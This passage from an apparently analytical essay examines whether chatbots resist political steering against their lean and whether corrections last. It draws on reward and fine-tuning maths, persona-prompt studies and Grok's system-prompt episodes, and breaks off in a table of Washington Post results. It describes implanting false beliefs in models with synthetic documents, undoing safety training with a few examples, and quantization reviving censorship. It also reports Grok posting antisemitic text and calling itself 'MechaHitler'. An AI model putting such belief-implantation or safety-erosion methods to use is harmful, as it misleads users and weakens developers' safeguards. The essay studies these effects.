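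The two measures can also rank shifts in opposite order. Bringing the chatbot to an even split takes a smaller reward margin than pushing it to 95%, but more than twice the KL divergence. Pushing it to 99% would take a margin of 3.21β, more than full reversal needs, but a KL divergence of only 0.181 nats. For very small shifts, the direction hardly matters. A five-point shift takes 0.0084 nats along the lean and 0.0074 against it.

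Whether steering this chatbot against its lean takes more pressure depends on what is held equal. The claim is false if the two changes are equal in percentage points. If they are equal in log-odds, the reward margin is the same in both directions by definition, but the KL divergence is higher against the lean. For instance, a margin of 1.39β moves the chatbot to 50% against the lean, with a KL divergence of 0.223 nats, or to 94% along it, with a divergence of 0.081 nats. If the comparison is between moving the chatbot firmly to the right and moving it firmly to the left, the claim is true but not very interesting, because the chatbot started much nearer to the left.

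Harmlessness training could reverse which direction needs the larger political reward. Suppose the developer keeps a harmlessness reward running while steering, and it gives left-leaning answers an extra 0.5β. The political reward then has to supply 1.27β to move the model against its lean to 65%, but only 1.06β to move it along its lean to 95%. This is the clearest way harmlessness training could make an equal step against the lean need more reward. But it depends on the harmlessness reward favouring the left, and Bhatia and colleagues found little political difference between preferred and rejected answers in the public harmlessness data.

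The formula describes where training ends if it runs until nothing more improves, but real training usually stops earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence, so results that assume training runs to completion are only suggestive of practice. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why the average reward in real reward training grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The figures in the table are best treated as a guide to the direction of the effect.

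### Supervised examples push hardest on unlikely answers

The calculation is different for supervised fine-tuning. A model gives each option a score, called a logit, which is then converted into a probability. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the gradient on each logit as the option's current probability, minus 1 if it is the option in the training example. For the chatbot that gives the left-leaning answer 80% of the time, the first right-leaning example produces a gradient of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 on the right-leaning answer's logit, while the first left-leaning example produces 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on the left-leaning answer's logit. The size of the gradient is how strongly the example pushes the logit, so the example against the lean pushes four times as hard.

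*InfoSFT* (2026) reaches the same ratio by a different argument. It treats supervised fine-tuning as reward training in which the example answer's effective reward is 1 divided by its probability. That reward is 5 for the right-leaning answer and 1.25 for the left-leaning one.

Suppose a toy model has only two logits, one for each side, and each training example changes them by a tenth of the gradient. If the model starts at 80% left, it takes about 5 right-leaning examples to reach 65%, 10 to reach 50% and 32 to reach 20%. Reaching 95% takes about 82 left-leaning examples. Even a full reversal takes fewer examples than a 15-point step along the lean, because examples that the model already predicts well change its logits very little.

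The toy numbers can't predict how many examples a company needs, because real models have billions of shared parameters and an example answer has hundreds of tokens, most of which would suit either side. But the toy numbers help explain why a few hundred examples have moved real models a long way against their lean, and why measuring training pressure by the number of examples will often make that direction look easier.

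The result also depends on the training method. Some newer methods multiply each token's loss by the token's own probability, so that unlikely tokens change the model less. For the chatbot at 80%, this makes the first push equal in both directions, at 0.2 × 0.8 on the right and 0.8 × 0.2 on the left. Switching to such a method would remove the advantage against the lean, even with the same data and chatbot.

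### When reward training has nothing to reward

Reward training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, depends on the model already producing some of the answers that the developer wants. The formulas in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) show that the gradient in reward training averages over answers that the model itself has produced. If a right-leaning answer turns up 20% of the time, 100 samples will contain about 20 to reward. But if the developer wants a long answer of a kind that the model almost never writes, the samples may contain none.

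Suppose the desired essay depends on 20 choices, such as an opening appeal to tradition or a particular reply to an objection, and that the model makes each one half the time. It will write the whole essay about once in a million attempts, so a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of producing it. Adding outside examples to reward training doesn't always help. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) warns that the usual way of weighting such examples reinforces tokens that are already likely and ignores unlikely new ones.

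*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for the same problem. Its remedy is to push the model strongly toward unlikely tokens in a teacher's answer, then remove the extra push once the model has learned to produce them. A simpler remedy is to fine-tune on written examples before using rewards, which is already the usual order of post-training.

This gives the argument about resistance some support, but only in a narrow case. A developer might find it hard to produce elaborate conservative essays with reward training alone if the chatbot never wrote anything like them, but the same could be true of elaborate Maoist essays. The difficulty depends on how rare the answer is, and a chatbot that leans left on average can still produce plenty of ordinary conservative arguments.

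### How far a model moves and where it ends up

Most direct comparisons of the two directions use prompts, which are much cheaper than training. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, system prompts that described a political persona. There were twelve personas, each 70 to 250 words long, covering four political directions at three strengths. Each chatbot answered 70 questions ten times with each persona and ten times with none, which produced 63,700 answers in total.

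The questionnaire places answers on scales from 0 to 100, and Bućan and colleagues compared the directions using two measures, displacement and proximity. Displacement is how far a model moved from its baseline on a plane with an economic and a social axis. Proximity is the model's distance from the extreme that the persona called for, so a smaller number means it came closer. These are the averages for the strongest personas.

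| Persona | Displacement | Remaining distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

On economics, displacement and proximity to the target rank the two directions differently. The models moved further when steered right but came closer to the target when steered left. Bućan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that six of the seven models began on the economic left, so they started further from the target on the right and could move more without getting as close to it. A researcher who measured only displacement would conclude that models are easier to steer right, while one who measured only proximity would conclude the opposite.

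Starting positions explain the social results less well. The authoritarian personas moved the models further than the libertarian ones did and brought them closer to the target, possibly because the social axis runs from progress to tradition, which doesn't quite match the difference between these personas. The questionnaire's separate government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, fits them better.

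The models started at about 56 on that axis, close to the middle. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 points, to about 6, and the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points, to about 85. If each persona had moved the models all the way to its end of the scale, the starting position would have made the authoritarian shift 12 points larger. The actual difference was 20.6 points. A general resistance to authoritarian answers can't explain the rest, because the models followed the authoritarian persona more fully.

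Displacement can also include movement along an axis that the prompt did not mention. In a smaller follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on government but left out the social axis. The models' social scores still differed by 32 to 62 points between personas, and the authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model into the traditional half. When other personas named both an economic and a social position, all seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the two familiar combinations, left with progressive and right with traditional, than to the unusual ones. The models may have learned these combinations from text, or the questions may link the two axes. Either way, a 50-point shift to the right on this plane is partly a shift towards tradition.

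### When a stronger push moves a model less

Comparing two directions at a single strength can mislead, because more pressure doesn't always produce more movement, an effect Bućan and colleagues call saturation. On the economic axis, five of the seven models ended further left with the middle version of the left-wing persona than with the most extreme one. Across the whole plane, three of the seven moved a shorter distance under the extreme version than under the middle one.

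The models chose the neutral option 38% of the time at baseline but only 2% of the time under the extreme left-wing persona, so they were not retreating into neutral answers. Bućan and colleagues leave open whether the cause is safety training that limits extreme answers, the models reaching the limit of the positions they learned, or a fault in the prompt or the questionnaire. The questionnaire is a plausible cause, because a persona that regards all private wealth as theft might reject mild company regulation that a moderate social democrat would support, and that answer would count as a move to the right.

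Saturation can distort any comparison of directions. If the left-wing persona's effect levels off before full strength and the right-wing one's doesn't, comparing only the strongest versions will exaggerate how easily the models move right. Researchers would need results at several strengths, as Chen and colleagues had when they varied the number of training examples.

### The same four models, measured twice

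Persona studies often report that chatbots move further right than left. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) had four small open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people, such as a sports coach or a historian. They then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each person's description. They concluded that the models shifted significantly towards the right-authoritarian corner and less towards the left-libertarian one, and suggested that pretraining data might be the reason.

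Their own economic results are more evenly divided. Mistral and Zephyr moved further left than right, while Llama and Qwen moved a long way right and barely responded to the left-libertarian label. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, a later and larger study by the same group, tested the same families at the same sizes with cleaned versions of the descriptions. The table compares the average economic shifts, where negative numbers are moves to the left.

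| Model | Left label, 2024 study | Left label, later study | Right label, 2024 study | Right label, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 | +1.18 | +1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 | +2.19 | +4.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 | +2.29 | +1.59 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 | +1.60 | +1.82 |

The response to the left-libertarian label changed sign for all four models. Small models' responses to this label are too fragile to reveal much about their pretraining. The label's ambiguity may partly explain the sign changes. In American usage, a libertarian usually favours free markets, so a model that gave more weight to "libertarian" than to "left" would move right on economics. "Right-authoritarian" has no such ambiguity, and it produced a shift to the right every time.

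The later study also tested three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, and these moved in the direction of each label. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10, they moved 0.90 to 1.77 points left and 4.67 to 5.55 points right. On the social axis, they moved about two points towards the libertarian end and about seven towards the authoritarian end.

A lack of room on the scale can't easily explain differences that large. The average chatbot in Rozado's tests stood at −3.69 on the economic axis, which leaves more than six points to the left. But the models may already have been close to the position they associate with "left-libertarian". If that position is about −5, a model that starts at −4 has only one point to move. To compare how well the models followed the two labels, researchers would need to know where a typical left-libertarian and a typical right-authoritarian stand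 on the test. An answer at the edge of the scale might be a poor imitation of either.

### One experiment and three ratios

Törnberg and Schimmel report the largest asymmetry. In their study, a conservative Republican asker moved the answers 8.0 times as far as a progressive Democrat did, with average shifts of 0.081 to the right and 0.010 to the left. They used Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of survey answers must change to match another.

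Other measures give much smaller ratios for the same experiment. Measured by the share of answers closer to Democrats', the rightward shift is about three times the leftward one in percentage points and about 1.8 times in log-odds, using the midpoints of the published ranges. The ratio of 8.0 is also sensitive to noise because its denominator, the leftward shift, is so small. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive asker no longer moved the answers closer to Democrats'. A safer summary is that the answers shifted a lot to the right and little or not at all to the left.

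The two descriptions of the asker also differed in how much new information they gave. Törnberg and Schimmel had the models state which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 strongly partisan questions. With no description, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. This rose 12 points to 87% for a progressive asker and fell 56 points to 19% for a conservative one. If chatbots adapt to what the asker seems to want, most of the asymmetry comes from their default assumption that the asker is on the left.

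Törnberg and Schimmel also argue against the idea that training has made chatbots resist conservative cues. Across the six models, those that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. Resistance should have produced the opposite pattern. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shift is measured from the starting position. If the six models had ended up in positions unrelated to where they started, those that started further left would still tend to show larger shifts. But the result doesn't support the idea of resistance, since all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions.

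### Why prompts don't settle questions about training

These results can't be assumed to carry over to training, because a prompt involves no optimization pressure. A left-wing persona and a right-wing persona may both be 200 words long, but a developer can't infer from that how many examples or how much reward it would take to produce the same shifts through training. If the results did carry over, they would count strongly against the argument that a left lean is hard to correct, because most of them show larger movements to the right.

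Prompts also test how well a model plays the role its system prompt describes, a skill that developers train deliberately. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, the persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while the choice of chatbot accounted for less than 3%. The persona's share was large partly because the personas were designed to be far apart. Even so, the models took on the roles readily, and they could do so without any change to how they answer when nobody assigns them one. Developers who train a model politically want to change those default answers.

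Even the direction of the larger shift depends on the kind of prompt. Descriptions of a conservative persona or asker produce large shifts to the right. Graham and colleagues' prompts with five example answers shifted GPT-4.1 on other subjects mainly to the left, although fine-tuning moved it about equally far both ways. Predictions of the effect of fine-tuning based on these prompts would have been wrong, and the direction of the error would have depended on which prompts were used.

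A developer can still use prompts to collect right-leaning answers and then fine-tune the model on them, as Rozado did in part for RightWingGPT. This also removes one obstacle to reward training, since the developer no longer has to wait for the model to produce a rare answer by chance. But a prompt can't show whether a trained change would last, because the prompt's effect ends when the developer removes it.

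A fair test would start with two copies of the same base model that lean equally far in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues have already fine-tuned copies of the same base models on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, so a suitable pair should be easy to make. One copy would give left-leaning answers 80% of the time, and the other would give right-leaning answers equally often. The researcher would train both to an even split with examples of equal quality. Both copies would have the same distance to cover, whether it was measured in percentage points, log-odds or KL divergence. If the left-leaning copy still needed more examples, its starting position could not be the reason, and the base model's own lean would become a plausible explanation.

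## Whether a correction against the lean wears off sooner

A change that is easy to make may also be easy to undo. If 100 examples can move a chatbot's answers to the right, another 100 may move them back. The experiments that moved models quickly in both directions therefore don't show whether a rightward change lasts as long as a leftward one.

A trained change can fail in several ways, and a model may withstand one of them and give way to another.

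| Test | What happens to the model | Where it happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated further training | The developer trains it on material with no political purpose, such as programming | Routine updates |
| Opposite training | Someone trains it on a few examples with the opposite lean | A user adapting an open model, or slanted examples in a mixed dataset |
| Compression | Someone stores its parameters with fewer digits | Running it on cheaper hardware |
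| Long or hostile conversation | A user argues with it, and its parameters stay the same | Everyday use |

To compare the two directions, a researcher would move one copy of a model to the left and another equally far to the right, then give both the same test. Most of the evidence covers only one direction or has nothing to do with politics.

### Unrelated further training

The closest political evidence comes from a pilot by Graham and colleagues. When they diluted their economics training answers with generic ones, the rightward shift faded far more than the leftward one. The loss varied by subject. On criminal justice, undiluted training had moved GPT-4.1 furthest right (0.32), but none of that shift remained after dilution, while the leftward copy kept 0.14 of its 0.20 shift. On the environment, the rightward copy kept 0.10 of its 0.25 shift.

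The pilot measures dilution, not wear, and its results cover only the ten subjects outside economics. Dilution may have confined the rightward change to economics without weakening it there. The diluted rightward copy behaved much like the original GPT-4.1 with five right-leaning answers in its prompt, which fits this reading. Both had an average shift close to zero and a shift of about 0.1 to the right on the environment. So dilution may have removed only the spread to subjects that GPT-4.1 didn't already connect with conservative economics.

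Graham and colleagues report the same asymmetry in extreme answers, but their evidence here is weak. On a scale where 1 means no extreme content, the original model scored 0.86 and the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.60. Dilution raised that copy's score to 0.78, most of the way back. The left-leaning copy scored 0.88 undiluted and 0.89 diluted, and they describe left-side extremity as essentially unchanged. But all these scores come from the prompts about hard-right views, on which the left-leaning copy had never become extreme, so dilution had nothing to remove. A fair comparison would need the diluted copies' scores on the hard-left prompts.

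Bach and colleagues did apply the unrelated training afterwards, but they studied safety. Besides the single round of fine-tuning on Dolly, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks in a row. After ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% of attacks succeeded. The figure was 11.8% when they used a random selection of the examples, 6.0% when they used examples with moderate gradients, and 3.0% when they used those with the smallest gradients. Using the examples with the smallest gradients lowered performance on the tasks by 1.8 points.

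They also measured how well each model's safety held up when its parameters changed. They shifted the parameters in 100 random directions and recorded how far the success rate of attacks stayed below 100%, on average. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 78.5 before the Dolly training and 57.0 after training on a random fifth of the data. Safety tends to collapse suddenly once the parameters leave the safe region. It is unknown whether political corrections fail in the same way. If they do, a chatbot could keep its corrected answers through several updates and lose them in the next, and a developer who tested only its answers would get little warning.

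Later training data can also lean left without anyone intending it, as Alpaca and OLMo 3's fine-tuning data do. Training on such data would wear away a rightward correction and preserve a leftward one, even if neither tended to revert on its own. To separate the two causes, a researcher would give the same training to a third, unsteered copy of the model and subtract its change in political lean from the changes in the other two.

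After training left-leaning and right-leaning copies of a model, Agiza and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Graham and colleagues did not train both copies on the same further material. This is the main gap in their evidence on whether the new leanings last. Just one extra round of training both copies on, say, customer service would be enough to show which reverted faster.

### A small dose of opposite training

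In the toy model with two logits, undoing a change can take a very different number of examples from making it. The model starts with 80% left-leaning answers. About 5 right-leaning examples lower that to 65%, and about 14 left-leaning ones bring it back to 80%. Raising it from 80% to 95% takes about 82 left-leaning examples, but about 9 right-leaning ones bring it back to 80%. Counted in examples, the change along the lean is harder to make and easier to reverse than the change against it.

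The comparison comes out differently when both copies get the same number of opposing examples. Five examples lower the copy at 95% to 88% and raise the copy at 65% to 72%, so each moves back about 7 points. The toy model gives no reason to expect a correction against the lean to wear off sooner. But its next step depends only on its current probabilities, whereas according to the elasticity hypothesis, a real model is drawn towards a distribution it learned long before.

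In real models, a small amount of further training can weaken or undo earlier training. In Ji and colleagues' rebound experiment, a few hundred unfavourable film reviews undid training on thousands of favourable ones. Bach and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and others that as few as ten examples can compromise a chatbot's safety training. Neither result concerns politics, and the safety result covers only one direction. Teaching the chatbot to refuse again might take just as few examples.

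The order of training probably matters more than the share of opposing examples. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on Democratic and Republican answers mixed together, an opposing minority of up to about 30% made little difference on new questions. The same examples might have a much larger effect if they came last. Developers who want a model to keep an old skill often mix some of the old examples into each new round of training, and they could protect a political correction the same way, whichever direction it went.

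### Rounding the parameters

The clearest case of a political correction being reversed involves Chinese state censorship. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. When asked what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, it could stop reasoning immediately and decline to answer. When researchers started its reasoning with the words "I know that", it described the protests. The fine-tuning had suppressed the answer without erasing the model's knowledge of the event.

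The American company Perplexity fine-tuned this model to remove the censorship and released the result as R1-1776, after which it found no censorship on a fixed set of test questions. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for topics that R1-1776 would refuse to discuss. The search found no return of the censorship in the full version, but a compressed version that stored each parameter as an 8-bit integer again refused topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party.

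Rounding is a likely explanation. An 8-bit format can store whole numbers from −127 to 127, so the software divides a group of parameters by a common step and rounds each result to the nearest whole number. If the largest parameter in the group is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a parameter of 0.523 is stored as 52, which stands for 0.52. If fine-tuning had raised that parameter to 0.524, it would still be stored as 52, so rounding would erase the effect of fine-tuning on it.

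Some small changes survive rounding. If fine-tuning raises every parameter in the group by 0.001, about nine in ten will round to the same value as before, and the rest will move up a full step of 0.01. The average change is still about 0.001, but it now comes from a haphazard tenth of the parameters. In a 4-bit format with whole numbers from −7 to 7, the step is about 0.18, so only about one parameter in 180 changes. Rounding may therefore remove a behaviour that depends on many tiny adjustments working together.

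This case doesn't fit elasticity well. Llama is Meta's model, so the Chinese censorship presumably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Removing it should then have moved the model back towards its base model, and elasticity predicts that such a change is easy to make and lasts. But compression brought the refusals back. Rounding can undo any small change, even one that moves a model towards its pretraining corpus, and the most recent correction is often small.

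Rounding a model's parameters works the same way whether a correction moved the model left or right. Corrections against the lean might even survive rounding better. If they take more optimization pressure, they may change the parameters more, and larger changes are more likely to survive. This is speculation, because extra pressure does not necessarily produce larger changes everywhere.

R1-1776 is also only one model, corrected in one direction. To find out whether direction matters, Rager and colleagues would have needed a second copy that was trained to censor more and compressed in the same way. A developer's political test results for the full model may not hold for the compressed versions that other people run.

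### Arguing with a model about what it has learned

Users can also challenge a correction in conversation with the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most careful tests of this kind, using false facts. They tested whether a model that has learned a falsehood will apply it in related tasks, defend it when challenged and represent it internally the way it represents true statements.

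Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each falsehood, another model wrote 40,000 documents that assumed it was true, such as news reports and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They sorted the falsehoods by how much each conflicted with what Llama already knew.

| Type of claim | Example |
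|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Plausible event within the training period | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Gross falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

In one test, a prompt warned the model that its recent fine-tuning was false and told it to answer from first principles. Another asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim it was trained on. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out the contradictions it caused. The model kept most of the plausible falsehoods and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. Obvious falsehoods were less robust. A model trained on an inverse cube law used it to solve physics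 problems, but could also identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and found that having it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering hardly changed its belief in the claims. The model rarely reversed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning.

Training usually worked better when the model already gave the false option a higher probability beforehand, and that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. This gives some real support to the argument about resistance, since it ties the success of a change to the model's prior.

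Applied to politics, though, it distinguishes between issues more than between left and right. If a chatbot already gives the conservative answer on the death penalty 20% of the time, training it to give that answer more often resembles implanting a plausible claim, which held up well. Training it to deny that the climate is warming, or that communist governments committed atrocities, resembles implanting the inverse cube law. If Hagendorff is right that some factual errors are more common on the far right, certain rightward changes would be brittle, but a developer can move a chatbot to the right on taxes or immigration without teaching it any of those errors.

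The comparison is limited because Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say their work leaves open the question of normative beliefs (beliefs about what is right or ought to happen). An opponent can catch a false claim about gravity by finding a contradiction, but a preference between retribution and mercy may not contradict anything else the model has learned. The preference may therefore be easier to defend, or it may be easier to give up because it isn't a matter of fact.

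Political conversation also adds a pressure that the debate about facts mostly lacked. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots change their answers to suit a user who declares a political side. If a progressive user argues a corrected chatbot back to the left, the correction hasn't necessarily worn off, because a conservative user might move an uncorrected chatbot just as far to the right. To find out whether it has, a researcher would have to test both corrected and uncorrected chatbots with users from each side.

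Corrections given only in a prompt are weaker than trained ones. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompts written to be as convincing as possible made Llama use a false claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to train a model to treat any text in a marked part of the prompt as true. This works better than prompting an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs still gave way under repeated push-back more easily than beliefs trained in with 10,000 documents each. These tests also used factual claims, not political views, but a developer who relies on a system prompt to keep a chatbot neutral should probably expect similar trouble in long arguments.

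### Training on the output of earlier models

A correction can also fade from one model to the next, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied this with tweets by United States senators. They fine-tuned a base model of between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on the tweets and had it write new ones. They added these and more of the senators' tweets to a pool, then trained a fresh base model on a sample from the pool. Each chain of models ran for 20 generations, and a larger Llama model judged the political lean of the generated tweets.

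The chains started from five sets of senators' tweets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. The generated tweets tended to become more neutral over successive generations. The share of extreme tweets fell on both sides, the share of moderate ones held steady, and the share of neutral ones rose. Most of the text was still about politics.

The average lean was less symmetrical. Chains that started at either extreme became milder. Chains that started moderately left moved further left, and chains that started moderately right crossed to the left. These movements are all consistent with a drift toward a point somewhat left of centre. Of all the evidence on durability, this comes closest to what the resistance argument predicts, because a mild rightward lean disappeared while a mild leftward one grew.

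Bias in the Llama judge could have produced the same pattern. Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the judge scored neutral tweets as slightly left, a drift towards neutrality would look like a drift to the moderate left. Comparing its scores with those of human raters, or of a judge known to err towards the right, could settle which explanation is right.

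The experiment also does not test how long a correction lasts in a single model. Each generation began with a fresh base model, and the lean faded in the text passed from one model to the next. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that their chains are much simpler than real development, where people filter the text and discard poor models.

The result bears on Musk's proposal to have a model rewrite its training corpus and then retrain it on the rewritten text, which is a loop of this kind. If larger models behave the same way, repeated rounds would weaken a strong lean in either direction. That might suit a developer who wanted neutrality, but one who wanted a firmly conservative or progressive chatbot would have to keep adding human writing from that side.

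### Breadth and consistency instead of direction

How long a political change lasts may depend mainly on how the developer taught it. A model that learns 200 conservative answers about economics could adopt a narrow rule and answer conservatively only on economics, or it could take on a conservative persona and answer that way on everything. Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and others as finding that the broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn. The narrow rule is harder because the model must also learn where economics stops, instead of only shifting something that many answers share.

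A broad change may outlast a narrow one in some tests but not in others. Later training on programming does not push a model to stop answering political questions as a conservative, so a broad change might survive it well. But training on a few progressive answers about a single subject might reverse the shared setting, and with it the change on all the other subjects. A narrow change would probably fade under unrelated training but be harder to reverse with opposing answers on other subjects. No experiment described so far has tested this directly.

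The same account may also explain the dilution pilot. Half the training answers came from an ordinary assistant, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to use the economist's manner only for some questions. On this reading, the left-leaning copy kept more of its spread because the original model already connected progressive economics with progressive answers elsewhere, as the five-example prompts showed. A conservative dataset covering many subjects could then make up for the missing connections.

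Slocum and colleagues found that models learn implanted facts better from more varied documents. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions produced them. At the lowest setting, the documents were paraphrases of one text. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but much worse when they had to apply the claim indirectly, for instance in an estimate that depended on it. Likewise, a model trained on many rewordings of the same political answers could show the correction on a questionnaire but not in ordinary use.

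Models also believed a claim more strongly when Slocum and colleagues revised the documents to agree with one another and state the claim plainly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect, and attributing them to well-known people and institutions had none. By analogy, an effective conservative dataset would need answers that hold to one position, but it wouldn't need famous authors.

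The amount of varied material mattered most for unlikely claims. Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, but belief in gross falsehoods grew stronger with more. For one such falsehood, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when 40,000 different documents were replaced with 2,000 repeated many times, with the same amount of training. Repetition weakened belief in the more plausible claims only a little. A developer training against a strong prior may therefore need more varied examples, which takes extra work but can be done with better data.

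Political datasets differ greatly in this respect. Graham and colleagues trained a model on answers about economics alone, while Rozado trained RightWingGPT on far more text by many writers. If political answers behave like implanted facts, RightWingGPT's lean should last longer, even though both models were trained in the same direction.

Training data can also differ in quality between the two sides of a single experiment, as Chen and colleagues' answers about gender did. If the rightward copy had reverted sooner than the leftward one, the mixed message in its training data would have been enough to explain it. A researcher would have to replace the weak answers and repeat the test before attributing the difference to the base model.

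## What Grok and other chatbots sold as conservative show

xAI and Gab, a right-wing social network, have both tried to sell a chatbot that leans less to the left than ChatGPT. Their products are a natural experiment in steering against a lean, but one with poor controls. Neither company has built a twin of its chatbot and steered it to the left, and a test of the finished product can't show how much political training went into it.

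Grok seemed at first to have failed as a conservative chatbot. Rozado tested it in December 2023 and found its politics close to ChatGPT's. Before the 2024 presidential election, The Free Press asked Grok and four other models whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris had the right platform on subjects such as healthcare, abortion and criminal justice. With one exception, the answer was always Harris.

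### Steering by system prompt

Most public information about xAI's attempts to change Grok concerns its system prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, lists several episodes. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it and the company had removed it. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

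Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt again, adding instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon noticed that Grok's answers had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

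On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with them and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the bot offline, deleted posts and reversed the change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

xAI's explanation was that the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Its engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see which ones matter, and blamed three lines that Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Musk's own summary was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

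If xAI is right, we can learn little about left and right from the episode. A chatbot that copies the tone of its users will sound like an antisemite when it talks to antisemites, and it might sound like a Stalinist when it talks to Stalinists. The episode is evidence against the simple view that pretraining and harmlessness training hold a model firmly in place, because a few sentences were enough to produce text far outside Grok's normal range without any optimization pressure.

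xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, as Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* reports. That can be only partly true. The prompt supplied the instruction, but the model's training determined how far it would follow it, and a chatbot with stronger harmlessness training might have refused. Running the same three lines on several other chatbots would show how much of the behaviour was specific to Grok.

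The New York Times analysis of Grok's drift during 2025 was also a test of prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, which lets programmers query a model directly. To recreate earlier versions, they supplied the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. The shifts they found therefore show how xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers, but not what training would have done.

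Grok's answers became more conservative from May onwards, except immediately after the antisemitic posts, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. FlowingData reports that the answers the July changes moved right were mainly about government and the economy, while those they moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

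The leftward answers are more likely due to a vague instruction than to the model resisting it, though FlowingData takes them as a sign of the limits on what Musk can do. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion. If the model had resisted the instruction, its answers would have stayed where they were, but they moved left.

The split between subjects also contradicts what elasticity would predict from the OLMo training data, that economic answers should be harder to change. But Grok's training data may differ from OLMo's, and a prompt doesn't test elasticity.

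Grok's prompts kept causing side effects after xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. The new model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that name. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the line xAI added to the prompt to fix this, which requires answers to come from "independent analysis". So by mid-2025, part of Grok's apparent politics came from what it looked up. This matters for the 2026 election study.

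### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six AI models political questions that researchers had designed. Each model had to answer in 30 words, with personalization switched off. A reporter then read every answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also checked that the models answered consistently. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

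| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
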